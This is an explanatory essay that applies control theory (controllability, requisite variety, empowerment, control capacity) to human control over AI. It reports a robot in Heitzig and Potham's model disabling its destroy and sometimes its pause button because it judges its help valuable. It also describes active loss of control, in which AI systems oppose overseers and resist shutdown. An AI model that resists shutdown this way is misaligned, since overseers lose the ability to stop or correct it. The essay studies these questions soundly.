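# Human control over AI systems: what it requires in interventions and in predictive models

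## What it means to control a system

Human control over an AI system is people's ability to bring what the system does, or what results from its use, to an outcome they have chosen. The idea is older than AI. In 1948 Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), described control as the use of communication and feedback to steer a system towards a goal. Engineers have since worked out in detail what a controller needs to do this. In AI, the term mostly appears in the phrase "loss of control". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists laws and codes that refer to loss of control, including the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53.

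On a simple account of control, the controller needs interventions that can change what the system does and enough foresight to choose the right one.

### The parts of a control problem

Adjusting a shower is a small control problem. The person is the controller, and the system is everything from the water heater to the shower head. The outcome is the temperature of the water on the skin. Turning the tap is an intervention, an action open to the controller that can change the system's state or its outcome. If someone starts the washing machine and the shower runs cold, that is a disturbance, an influence on the outcome that the controller does not choose. The feel of the water is an observation. The belief that a quarter-turn to the left makes the water warmer after about five seconds is a predictive model. A predictive model can be this crude or as elaborate as a computer simulation, as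 long as it lets the controller predict the effects of each intervention. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the controller may observe, such as "if the water is too cold, turn left a little and wait; otherwise leave the tap alone".

In *Safety management*, a paper on nuclear power and other hazardous industries, Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2012) write u for a system's inputs, y for its observed outputs and x for its state. The state x₀ at time t₀, together with the inputs from t₀ onwards, determines all later outputs, provided that disturbances count as inputs. Whatever happened before t₀ matters only through x₀. The temperature at the shower head is not enough to define the state. Two showers can both be running at 30 °C while one has scalding water halfway along the pipe, and their temperatures over the next ten seconds will then differ even if both bathers do the same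 thing. The state therefore includes the water in the pipe as well as the outcome, the temperature at the shower head.

In blind control, which engineers call open-loop control, the action does not depend on observing the state. For example, a bather might set the tap to yesterday's mark and step in without testing the water. Peet's *Lecture 1*, from a course on control systems, defines an open-loop controller as one that has actuation but no measurement. In feedback control, or closed-loop control, the bather feels the water and adjusts the tap.

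Blind control relies entirely on earlier experience of cause and consequence, so somebody has to work out a response in advance for every situation that may arise. Wahlström and Rollenhagen report that it was a common way to handle emergencies before the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, because a prepared response was expected to be better than one improvised in a hurry. With feedback, a poor forecast does less harm because each result can correct the next action, but a forecast is still needed. For example, a bather who forgets the five-second delay keeps turning left when the hot water is already on its way.

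### Knowing the state and knowing the response

People loosely use "the model" for two kinds of knowledge: how things stand now (how hot the water in the pipe is) and how the system responds (what a quarter-turn will do). Wahlström and Rollenhagen keep them apart. Their four necessary conditions for successful control are

- a system model, which predicts what an action will bring about;
- observability, meaning that the controller can work out the state from outputs it can measure;
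- controllability, meaning that it can move the state with inputs it can manipulate;
- a preference relation, which separates good outcomes from bad ones.

Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, give nearly the same list, drawn partly from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby: a goal, the ability to affect the state, a model of the process, and the ability to ascertain the state. But they list the current state first among the things the model must contain, alongside the ways the state can change, so the model again combines the two kinds of knowledge.

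In some industrial accidents, the operators did not know the state of the system they were controlling. At BP's Texas City refinery, where a unit exploded in 2005, one tower had no sensors above the maximum permitted liquid level, so the operators did not know how full it was. At Three Mile Island, a display indicated whether a valve had power, but the operators needed to know whether the valve was open.

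A batch reactor in England failed the other way. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to its condenser. It was specified to respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving every control unchanged. Just after catalyst had been added, when the flow of cooling water was only beginning to increase, the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It held the water at that low rate, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere. Every component had worked as specified. Leveson and Stephanopoulos attribute the accident to missing safety constraints on the software. A more accurate oil gauge would not have helped, because the problem was the specification, which in this report's terms was a policy whose consequences in that state nobody had foreseen.

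### Two responses, two needs

Suppose a system is equally likely to need response A or response B, and the controller has only one attempt. The controller then has a one-in-two chance of choosing correctly. For example, someone using an unmarked hotel shower lever may know the state of the system, that the water is too cold, but not the right response, because hot could be to the left or to the right. Someone who knows how the lever works but can't tell whether the water in the pipe is too hot or too cold doesn't know the state, and has the same chance of choosing correctly.

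| Chance of success | Knows which response is needed | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Has both A and B | 100% | 50% |
| Has only A | 50% | 50% |

A controller with both responses and a correct prediction always succeeds. With both responses but no knowledge, it succeeds half the time, however it chooses between them. With only A, it also succeeds half the time, and perfect knowledge lets it predict its failures but not prevent them. Starting from one response and no knowledge, adding only a second response or only perfect knowledge gains nothing, but adding both raises the success rate by fifty percentage points. That gain cannot sensibly be divided between the interventions and the model.

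Three of the cells are at 50% because the odds are even. If the system needs A nine times in ten, and the controller knows this, those cells rise to 90%, and having both variety and foresight adds only ten percentage points. How much control a person loses by losing either one therefore depends on how often the default action would have been right.

### Measuring knowledge in bits

Most controllers know something short of everything. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, has a measure for this. Entropy expresses how uncertain a quantity is. If its possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

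H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin lands heads or tails with probability ½ each, so its entropy is 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a friend looks at a fair coin and reports the result correctly nine times in ten, whichever side came up. Before the report, the uncertainty is 1 bit. After a report of "heads", heads has probability 0.9 and tails 0.1, so the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The report therefore provides about 0.53 bits of information. A report that is right only half the time provides none. One that is wrong nine times in ten also provides 0.53 bits, because a listener who knows this can reverse it.

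Now suppose heads means that the system needs response A and tails means that it needs response B. A controller who can make both responses and follows the report succeeds 90% of the time. A controller who can make only A receives the same 0.53 bits but succeeds only 50% of the time. Success also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of bits. A report that is right 75% of the time provides only 0.19 of the 1 bit needed to know the result for certain, but a controller with both responses can use it to raise success from 50% to 75%, half of the possible gain.

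### Control as setting and reaching goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that even writers who discuss the loss of control over AI at length seldom establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. This definition excludes travelling faster than light, which is not plausibly attainable, winning the lottery without cheating, which nobody can do reliably, and the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does.

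They then derive four requirements.

1. The controller must be able to set goals, and to set new ones when the old ones fail or stop serving their purpose.
2. It needs a working control loop, in which sensing leads to a decision, the decision to an intervention, and the intervention to fresh sensing.
3. Its means must have enough capacity to counter the disturbances they meet, which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety, after Ashby.
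4. Where the work passes through subordinate parts, the goals of those parts must be sufficiently aligned with the controller's own.

Their example of the last is a delivery company. The company does not steer its trucks, but it needs drivers who aim to arrive on time. If a driver also wants to learn the guitar after hours, that is no concern of the company's. (Chin and colleagues use "system" for the means a controller employs, here the trucks and drivers, where engineers usually mean the thing under control.)

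Much of this restates the engineers' conditions. Sensing needs observability, intervention with enough capacity amounts to controllability, and Chin and colleagues hold that good decisions need a good model of the environment. The alignment of subordinates also fits the engineers' terms, since a driver with other plans is a part of the company's system that the company failed to predict or could not influence. Goal-setting is harder to fit into those terms, because Wahlström and Rollenhagen take a preference relation as given and ask how to satisfy it. For Chin and colleagues, a person who can no longer form or revise goals has lost control even if the machinery still runs perfectly, and an account of control based only on interventions and foresight does not cover that loss.

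### What counts as losing control of an AI

Most definitions of loss of control concern the AI itself and people's failure to constrain it, but they differ on how severe the loss must be. In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the systems must operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, as reproduced in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible", which includes cases where recovery is possible but ruinous. The EU's Code of Practice, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower bar. It refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not require the loss to be permanent. A US bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, quoted by Stix and colleagues,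 sets a still lower bar. It covers any system that behaves contrary to its programming or operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which, read literally, includes a lot of ordinary faulty software.

A broad definition of loss of control suits some purposes but not others. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* reserves the term for catastrophic cases, on the ground that they require a different urgency of response. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the concept "poorly defined to date" and said it covers a very wide spectrum. Under some interpretations, a chatbot that gets around a guardrail is a loss-of-control event. Stix and colleagues try to accommodate these different uses by grading cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). "Deviation" is harm that people can contain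 fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control is great damage that they can contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, come closest to the two-part account. They say loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. The controller must be able to predict the outcome at stake, in as much detail as matters, but not every action. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who, with a dog, moves a flock where it should go without controlling each sheep at every moment.

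Uuk and colleagues also adopt the *International AI Safety Report*'s distinction between passive and active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people hand decisions to AI systems out of trust or competitive pressure, until the decisions become too complex or opaque to supervise. In active loss of control, the systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose their overseers. Passive loss of control can begin while people are still able to shut a system down, if they can no longer foresee its behavior well enough to know when they should. A system that actively resists may also prevent them from shutting it down.

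Some definitions use the term "oversight" and others use "control". In a broad sense, oversight is supervision of an AI system by people who can intervene in the system or its effects. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish the terms more sharply. They reserve "control" for technical and operational measures that prevent failures before or during a system's operation, and use "oversight" for review after the event and for policy and governance. In practice the two are connected, because a reviewer who spots a failure in advance still needs some control to stop it.

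### The AI and what people want from it

Control over an AI is different from control over the things people care about, such as a food supply or a fair trial, and people can lose either one while keeping the other. Chin and colleagues argue that the literature often assumes that losing one leads to losing the other without showing how. They mention the use of AI to swamp courts with fake evidence and research journals with fake submissions. Judges and editors are losing control because they have more to sift than they can manage, even though each tool may be doing exactly what its user asked and no AI has gained control. People may also keep control of what matters to them without directing the AI, just as the delivery company gets its parcels delivered without doing any of the driving.

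In an essay on the theory of agents, tsvibt (2022) gives a mechanical example of the same distinction. Somebody sets the heating to 90 °F and also switches on a window air conditioner. The room still gets hot, because the air conditioner makes the furnace work harder but barely changes the temperature.

Control also differs from alignment. Uuk and colleagues call an AI system aligned with a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. They hold that alignment with the developer is sufficient for the developer's control but not necessary, because safety measures might also contain an unaligned system. They add that there is dispute over whether such measures can be sufficient for highly capable systems.

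Alignment is sufficient for control only if the system's objectives follow the developers' intentions as those change. Suppose that an AI robustly pursues what its developers intended last year and that nothing they do now can alter its course. The outcome may be the one they wanted, but they don't control it, because they couldn't change it if they changed their minds.

Alignment training may give one party control over a system at another's expense. A chatbot that refuses a user's instruction because of this training does what its developer wants, which leaves the user with less control over it.

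## A vehicle that loses an actuator: which outcomes interventions can reach

To see how the available interventions limit control, suppose that the controller has a perfect predictive model and always knows the vehicle's state. Only the interventions available to it vary.

The system is a vehicle on a straight track, and its state consists of its position p and its velocity v. In each time step the velocity adds to the position, and the thrust u adds to the velocity:

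p(next) = p + v

v(next) = v + u

Suppose the vehicle also has a shifter, which moves it a chosen distance along the track in one step without changing its velocity. No real vehicle has quite such a device, but it contrasts usefully with the thruster. If one of the two breaks, the controller can use only the other.

### Kalman's rank test

Engineers call a system controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. According to the IEEE, Rudolf Kalman first formalised this property in 1960. Sontag (1991), in *Kalman's controllability rank condition*, credits him with the simple test for it that is used throughout the analysis of linear systems.

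In a linear system, the next state is a fixed combination of the present state and the input. With x for the state (p, v),

x(next) = Ax + Bu

Here A describes how the state develops by itself and B describes where the input enters. For the thruster, B is (0, 1), because thrust adds nothing to the position in that step and its full amount to the velocity. Lecture notes from Purdue University write out the result of applying the rule repeatedly. After two steps it is

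x(2) = A²x(0) + AB·u(0) + B·u(1)

The first term is the state the vehicle would coast to without thrust. AB is the effect, by the end of the second step, of one unit of thrust in the first step, and B is the effect of one unit in the second. The controller can add any multiple of each. These combinations reach every position and velocity unless AB and B are parallel, in which case they reach only a line.

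The rank test extends this to a state with n variables. It uses the matrix whose columns are B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. The system is controllable exactly when the rank of this matrix, the number of independent directions among its columns, is n.

For the thruster, AB is (1, 1). A unit of thrust in the first step raises the velocity by 1, and that velocity moves the vehicle by 1 in the next step. Since (1, 1) and (0, 1) point in different directions, the rank is 2, and the thruster can bring the vehicle from any state to any other in two steps. To move the vehicle from rest at 0 to rest at 1, the thruster applies +1 and then −1. After the first step the vehicle is still at 0 but moving at 1, and after the second it is at rest at 1.

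For the shifter, B is (1, 0). AB is also (1, 0), because a shift in position in the first step carries over to the second without changing the velocity. The rank is therefore 1, and longer sequences don't raise it, since every further column is also (1, 0). If the vehicle was moving at 3 when the thruster failed, it will keep moving at 3, and a controller with a perfect model can predict this but can't change it.

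How much the loss matters depends on which outcomes the controller cares about. If only position matters, the shifter is better than the thruster. It can put the vehicle anywhere in one step, while the thruster needs two, and it can hold a moving vehicle in place by shifting it back by v every step. Engineers call control over an output such as position "output controllability", and a system can have it without being fully controllable. The shifter is not enough if a passenger needs to get off, because velocity then matters too.

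A controllable system also won't necessarily stay where the controller puts it. The thruster can bring the vehicle to position 1 with a velocity of 1, but a step later the vehicle will be at position 2. The test in this form covers only linear systems, but the Purdue notes point out that linear models often approximate nonlinear systems well enough to design a controller, and Sontag reviews extensions of the test to nonlinear systems. Nobody can write down an A and a B for a company that uses a language model, so in most AI cases the useful part of the test is its underlying question of whether the available interventions act, directly or indirectly, on what needs to change.

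### Weak interventions and lost time

The rank test ignores the size of the inputs. Suppose the thruster can give at most 0.5 in either direction. The rank is still 2, but the vehicle now needs three steps instead of two to move from rest at 0 to rest at 1, because the distance it covers in the first two steps equals its first thrust, which is at most 0.5.

| Step | Thrust | Position afterwards | Velocity afterwards |
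|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Weaker thrusters take longer still. The fastest way to cover a distance, starting and ending at rest, is to accelerate at full thrust for the first half of the time and brake at full thrust for the second. With a maximum thrust of 0.01, the same move takes 20 steps, ten times as long as with the original thruster, which was a hundred times stronger.

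The vehicle can afford this because it stays put until the controller moves it. In an unstable system, deviations grow if nobody corrects them. For example, suppose that the copies of a malicious program double every hour and that staff can then delete up to 100 of them:

copies(next) = 2 × copies − deletions

If staff start at 90 copies and delete as many as they can, the numbers after each hour are 80, 60, 20 and 0. If they start at 110 copies, the numbers are 120, 140, 180 and rising. At exactly 100 copies they can hold the number steady but never reduce it. An outbreak of 30 copies is easy to deal with, and an hour later, at 60, it still is, but after two hours there are 120 and the staff have lost. Their power to delete is the same as it was at the start, and so is their knowledge of how the program spreads. If they could delete only 50 copies an hour, the point of no return would be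 50 copies instead of 100. Weaker interventions therefore cost more than time in an unstable system, because they also shrink the set of states from which recovery is possible. (All this assumes that every deletion works. Interventions with uncertain effects raise a further problem.)

### Requisite variety

A controller with enough force and time may still have too few different responses. Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns this limit. He explained it as a game, in a passage that the online post *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety* quotes. A disturbance D selects a row of a table. A regulator R sees the row and selects a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. In one of Ashby's tables, every row has a column that gives the outcome R wants, so R can win every time.

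R cannot always fully correct a disturbance. Suppose wind pushes the vehicle between 1 and 9 metres past its mark, and the controller can pull it back by 0, 1 or 2 metres after measuring how far it has moved. The cells give the vehicle's final distance from the mark in metres.

| Push | Pull back 0 | Pull back 1 | Pull back 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | **1** | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | **1** |
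| 4 | **4** | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | **4** | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | **4** |
| 7 | **7** | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | **7** | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | **7** |

The controller reduces nine possible outcomes to three by choosing the cells in bold, and no policy can do better. No number appears twice in the same column, so each response can turn at most one push into a given outcome. With three responses, at most three pushes can lead to the same outcome, so nine pushes leave at least three outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. If the pushes are equally likely, the uncertainty about the outcome is at least log₂ 9 − log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Heylighen and Joslyn (1993) note in *The Law of Requisite Variety* that the probabilistic form of the law corresponds closely to one of Shannon's theorems about communication.

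The law applies only when, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. If a wall at the mark stopped the vehicle whatever the wind did, a single response would deal with all nine pushes. The law also gives only the minimum number of outcomes. A controller that could pull the vehicle back by 0, 10 or 20 metres would still have three responses, but no number would appear twice in the table, and nine outcomes would remain. The smallest number of outcomes is also not always the best result. To keep the vehicle as near the mark as possible, the controller would pull it back further than in the bold cells, and the vehicle would end up anywhere from 0 to 7 metres away, which is eight different outcomes.

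A human reviewer who can only approve or reject what an AI system proposes has two responses. Suppose the system drafts changes to a company's database, and a draft may contain any of nine faults. Each fault may cause a different kind of damage if the reviewer approves the draft, but rejecting it leaves the database as it was, whichever fault the draft contained. Rejection works like the wall, and the law's condition fails, so the reviewer can keep all nine faults out of the database with one response. But neither response lets the reviewer get the change made correctly.

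Doing nothing may also have different consequences in each case. If each draft was meant to close a different security hole, rejection leaves a different hole open each time. The condition then holds again, and nine situations with two responses lead to at least five outcomes. The reviewer can gain variety by editing drafts, sending them back with instructions, or asking for several and choosing among them, although that choice is limited to what the AI system produces.

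### Measuring reach in bits

Counting responses overstates what a controller can do if several of them lead to the same place. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, who count the law of requisite variety among the forerunners of their approach, use a measure called empowerment that avoids this. They were looking for a general-purpose drive that could guide an organism when it has no specific goal, and their suggestion was that it should prefer states in which it has more influence over what it will later perceive. With a for the agent's actions and s for what its sensors register afterwards, empowerment is

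E = max I(a; s)

where I is mutual information and the maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel from a to s. It depends on what the agent could do, whatever it actually does. In the usual version the agent chooses a whole sequence of actions in advance, so this is a measure of blind control.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when every action has only one possible result, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can reach. Suppose the vehicle starts at rest and the controller chooses −1, 0 or +1 in each of two steps, which gives nine sequences. With the thruster, all nine lead to different combinations of position and velocity, so the controller's empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. With the shifter, the vehicle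 can only end up at rest at −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, so empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

If the controller's sensors register only position, the order reverses. The thruster's nine sequences then lead to three distinguishable results, or 1.58 bits, while the shifter still has 2.32. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the choice of sensor as a way to select which parts of the state an agent seeks to control. If thrusts can take any value, the number of reachable states is infinite, so the paper adds noise to the sensor and limits the strength of the actions to make the capacity finite. The matrix that maps actions to the later state is the one from Kalman's test. The test counts the directions in which the controller can move the state, and empowerment also reflects how far the controller can move the state in each direction compared with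 the noise.

Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. If a person has two buttons, and each produces its intended result 90% of the time and the other button's result 10% of the time, empowerment is about 0.53 bits, the same as the information in the friend's report about the coin. If each button produces the two results equally often, empowerment is zero.

Salge and colleagues describe the first example in the empowerment literature, a maze of ten squares by ten. The agent can move north, south, east or west or stay where it is, so it has 3,125 sequences of five actions, but most of them end in the same few squares. Depending on where the agent starts, its empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 bits, or about 11 reachable squares, to 5.52 bits, or about 46, with the lowest values in the dead ends. Over 100 steps, the agent can reach every square from every other, so its empowerment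 is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever it starts, and no longer differs between good and bad positions.

In another experiment, the agent was on an open grid with a box in the middle. When the agent could both push the box and perceive its position, its empowerment was higher near the box. When it could push the box but not perceive it, its empowerment was the same everywhere. When the box was fixed in place, empowerment was lower in the squares around it because the box blocked the agent's way, whether or not the agent could perceive it. Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a combined measure of controllability and observability, and in this experiment the box increased the agent's empowerment only when the agent could both move and perceive it.

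### Whether the controller knows which action leads where

One weakness of empowerment as a measure of a person's control is that the usual calculation leaves out whether they know which action leads to which outcome. It covers only what they can do and what they can perceive afterwards. Suppose a robot offers someone two buttons, one that makes it bring tea and one that makes it bring coffee. An outsider who knows the wiring will calculate an empowerment of 1 bit whether or not the buttons are labelled, but without labels, a person who wants tea has only an even chance of getting it.

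The theory offers a partial answer. Klyubin and colleagues distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true state of the world, from subjective empowerment, which uses only the agent's own sensor readings. If the wiring is equally likely to be either way round and the person can't tell which, then as far as they know each button brings tea half the time, and their subjective empowerment is zero. But both versions are maxima over everything an agent could do, so they leave out mistakes and confusion, which matter a lot when the agent is human. They also don't distinguish between having a strategy that would work and knowing which one it is, as when someone faces a lock without knowing the combination.

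Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that includes these things. Their aim is practical. They want AI systems to choose their actions so as to preserve and increase people's power, in place of pursuing some other reward. The AI system, which they call the robot, doesn't try to find out what anyone actually wants. It considers a wide range of goals that a person might have and estimates, for each goal g, the probability V(g) that the person would achieve it if they tried, given what they know, how well they reason and what others are likely to do. The person's power in bits is

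W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum is over all the possible goals. Heitzig and Potham make ζ greater than 1, so that reliable success counts for more than a gamble, and suggest 2 as a natural value. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log₂ (4 × ¼), which is zero.

With labels on the buttons, a careful person can get whichever drink they want, tea or coffee, so their power W is 1 bit. Without labels, the probability of getting the drink they want is one half in each case, so W is log₂ (¼ + ¼), or −1 bit. Negative values occur where results are uncertain and the person has little influence over them. A robot that tries to maximise this measure has a reason to label its buttons, but one that tries to maximise objective empowerment does not. Heitzig and Potham get this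 result by having the robot assume that people expect the worst of any action it hasn't ruled out. They say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for its realism. It gives the robot a reason to commit in advance to how it will respond when someone presses a button or gives an order.

The measure also falls when there are too many options. Suppose that someone choosing from a menu is e³, or about 20, times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. With ζ at 2, their power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options and drops to 1.5 bits with 100, because they then usually choose wrongly. Empowerment would instead rise from 4.2 bits with 19 options to 6.6 with 100.

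*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives much of the same approach from axioms and works out further consequences, including that the robot will sometimes ask for confirmation. In an example where a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, the robot's best policy is to wait for the order and one confirmation before acting, because the delay from more checks would outweigh the benefit of preventing more mistakes.

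Both papers combine people's power in a way that protects those who have least. With the 2025 paper's settings, no gain to someone who already has at least one bit of power can make up for taking away another person's last choice between two things, which reduces that person's power from one bit to none.

There is little evidence that a robot would behave like this in practice. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a grid world where a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. The robot didn't know the goal and received no reward for helping the person reach it. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging, but the world was tiny and contained only one simulated person, who behaved as the robot assumed people do. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical, and large-scale tests are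 left to later work.

The measure's accuracy therefore depends on the robot's model of the people it serves. If the model overestimates what they understand, the robot will credit them with power they don't have, a danger Heitzig and Potham call wishful thinking. Knowledge also counts only as far as it helps people get what they might want, so the robot may have a reason to give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs help them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the gap between what people believe about others and how others behave.

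People may also depend on the robot for much of the power it protects, and they would lose that power if the robot failed. To discourage this dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will start to act at random or even work to reduce human power.

Dependence also affects whether people can stop the robot. In the example from Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper, the robot can disable a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings, it leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive the person of its help. It also disables the pause button if it expects people to use the buttons too often or if its help adds enough to their power. Heitzig and Potham doubt that this is clearly undesirable, since the robot does it only when total human power, as they measure it, goes up. But a person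 who disagreed with the robot's estimate of its usefulness would then have no button to stop it.

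## An unstable system whose controls have uncertain effects

The vehicle's controller could predict exactly what each intervention would do, but its interventions were limited. Now suppose a controller can intervene as strongly as it likes and always sees the system's state, but can't predict how much effect an intervention will have. A government trying to cool an overheating economy is in roughly this position if it can change taxes as much as it likes but the effect of a tax rise varies unpredictably from year to year. Economists have used models of this kind, as Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977) note in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*.

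Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, study the simplest version:

X[n+1] = a(X[n] + B[n]U[n])

X[n] is the state at step n, measured as a distance from where the controller wants it. The growth factor a multiplies the state at each step and is greater than 1, which makes the system unstable. U[n] is the intervention. B[n] is the gain, the amount by which one unit of intervention moves the state. The gain takes a new random value at each step, independent of earlier ones. The controller knows the probability distribution of the gain but learns its value only after acting.

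Suppose that a is 2 and the state is 1. If the gain were always 1, the controller could set U to −1 and bring the state to zero in one step, however fast the system grows. If the gain turns out to be 0.5, the same intervention removes only half the deviation, the system doubles what remains, and the state returns to 1. If the gain is 1.5, the intervention overshoots to −0.5, which the system doubles to −1.

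Because the state depends on chance, "stabilising" the system can mean several things. The usual criterion is second-moment stability, which requires the average of X² over many possible runs to always stay below some fixed bound. Squaring gives large deviations extra weight.

### How much growth a controller can offset

Suppose that the controller always responds in proportion to the state, so that U[n] = dX[n] for some number d. Then

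X[n+1] = a(1 + dB[n])X[n]

and the average of X² is multiplied at each step by a² times the average of (1 + dB)². If the gain has mean μ and standard deviation σ, that second average is

1 + 2dμ + d²(μ² + σ²)

It is smallest when d = −μ/(μ² + σ²), where it equals σ²/(μ² + σ²). The average of X² therefore shrinks if a²σ²/(μ² + σ²) is less than 1. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

log₂|a| < ½ log₂(1 + μ²/σ²)

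The right-hand side is the second-moment control capacity, which is the fastest growth, in bits per step, that the controller can offset. Ranade and Sahai prove that no other policy does better, even one that remembers the whole history. They also note that the expression closely resembles Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy communication channel, with the signal-to-noise ratio in place of μ²/σ².

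With a mean gain of 1, the results are as follows.

| Standard deviation of the gain | Best intervention | Control capacity (bits per step) | Growth factors it can offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −X | unlimited | any |
| 0.25 | −0.94X | 2.04 | below 4.12 |
| 0.5 | −0.8X | 1.16 | below 2.24 |
| 1 | −0.5X | 0.5 | below 1.41 |
| 2 | −0.2X | 0.16 | below 1.12 |

The best intervention is smaller when the gain is less predictable, because the error grows with the size of the push. A controller that ignored the uncertainty and always applied −X would do worse. If the gain had a standard deviation of 0.5, this controller could stabilise the system only if the growth factor were below 2. With a standard deviation of 1, it could not stabilise any growing system, although the best policy can stabilise growth of up to 41% a step. A more powerful actuator doesn't help, because if every push has ten times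 the effect, μ and σ both rise tenfold and their ratio stays the same.

Ordinary disturbances, which add to the state regardless of what the controller does, have a much milder effect. Ranade and Sahai show that a proportional policy that stabilises the system without them still stabilises it when there are random disturbances and random measurement errors, as long as these are not too extreme. The state then keeps fluctuating, but the average of its square stays bounded.

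### The uncertainty threshold principle

The second-moment limit predates the term "control capacity" by forty years. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, let both the growth factor and the gain vary at random, and looked for the policy that minimizes the total penalty for deviations and for the effort of correcting them. If the uncertainty exceeds a certain threshold, this minimum grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so the problem has no solution over an unlimited future.

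They wrote the system as x(next) = ax + bu. When a and b vary independently, their threshold parameter is

m = E[a²] − (E[a]E[b])²/E[b²]

where E stands for the average, and a solution exists only if m is less than 1. If a is fixed, m reduces to a²σ²/(μ² + σ²), so the condition is the same as the one above.

Barratt and Boyd (2018), in *Stochastic Control with Affine Dynamics and Extended Quadratic Costs*, reproduced the original numerical example, in which the mean growth factor is 1.1 and the mean gain is 1. They computed the cost over 50 steps for gain variances from 0 to 5.76 and found that it diverged when the variance was too large. The formula puts the threshold at 4.76, a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the gain is normally distributed, an intervention at that threshold pushes the state the wrong way almost a third of the time, so a controller can stabilise a slowly growing system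 even with very unreliable interventions. Uncertainty about the growth factor is harder to overcome. Even if the gain is known exactly, no policy can stabilise the system once the variance of the growth factor reaches 1, because the controller has to act before it learns how much the state is about to grow.

Ku and colleagues showed that an optimal policy can leave the system unstable when the controller discounts the future, as economists usually do. If each step's cost counts for α times as much as the previous step's, an optimal policy exists whenever m is below 1/α, but the system is stable only if m is below 1. Suppose that α is 0.9, the gain has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the growth factor is 1.45. Then m is about 1.05, which is below 1/0.9, or 1.11. The average of X² rises by at least 5% a step, while the weight on it falls by 10%. The total cost is therefore finite even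 though the deviations grow without limit, and a controller that tracked only the cost would not detect that growth.

The threshold also assumes that the controller can choose an intervention of any size. *Explicit Solution for Constrained Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Control with Multiplicative Noise* (2017) gives an example in which m is only 0.40, but the constraints require an intervention between three and four times the size of the state at every step. The cost then grows without limit, because they rule out the smaller intervention that would work.

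### A push in an unknown direction

Suppose the gain is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each push has its full effect, but the controller can't tell which direction it will move the system. The mean gain is zero, so the second-moment control capacity is ½ log₂ 1, which is also zero. Any push makes the average of X² larger than no push would, so the best policy is to do nothing, which can't stabilise a growing system.

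If the controller learns the sign just before acting, it can push the right way and bring the state to zero in one step, whatever the growth factor. That one bit raises the control capacity from zero to infinity. The controller already knew the odds and could see the state perfectly, but it didn't know how the system would respond to this particular push. Learning the sign only afterwards doesn't help, because the next sign is independent of the last.

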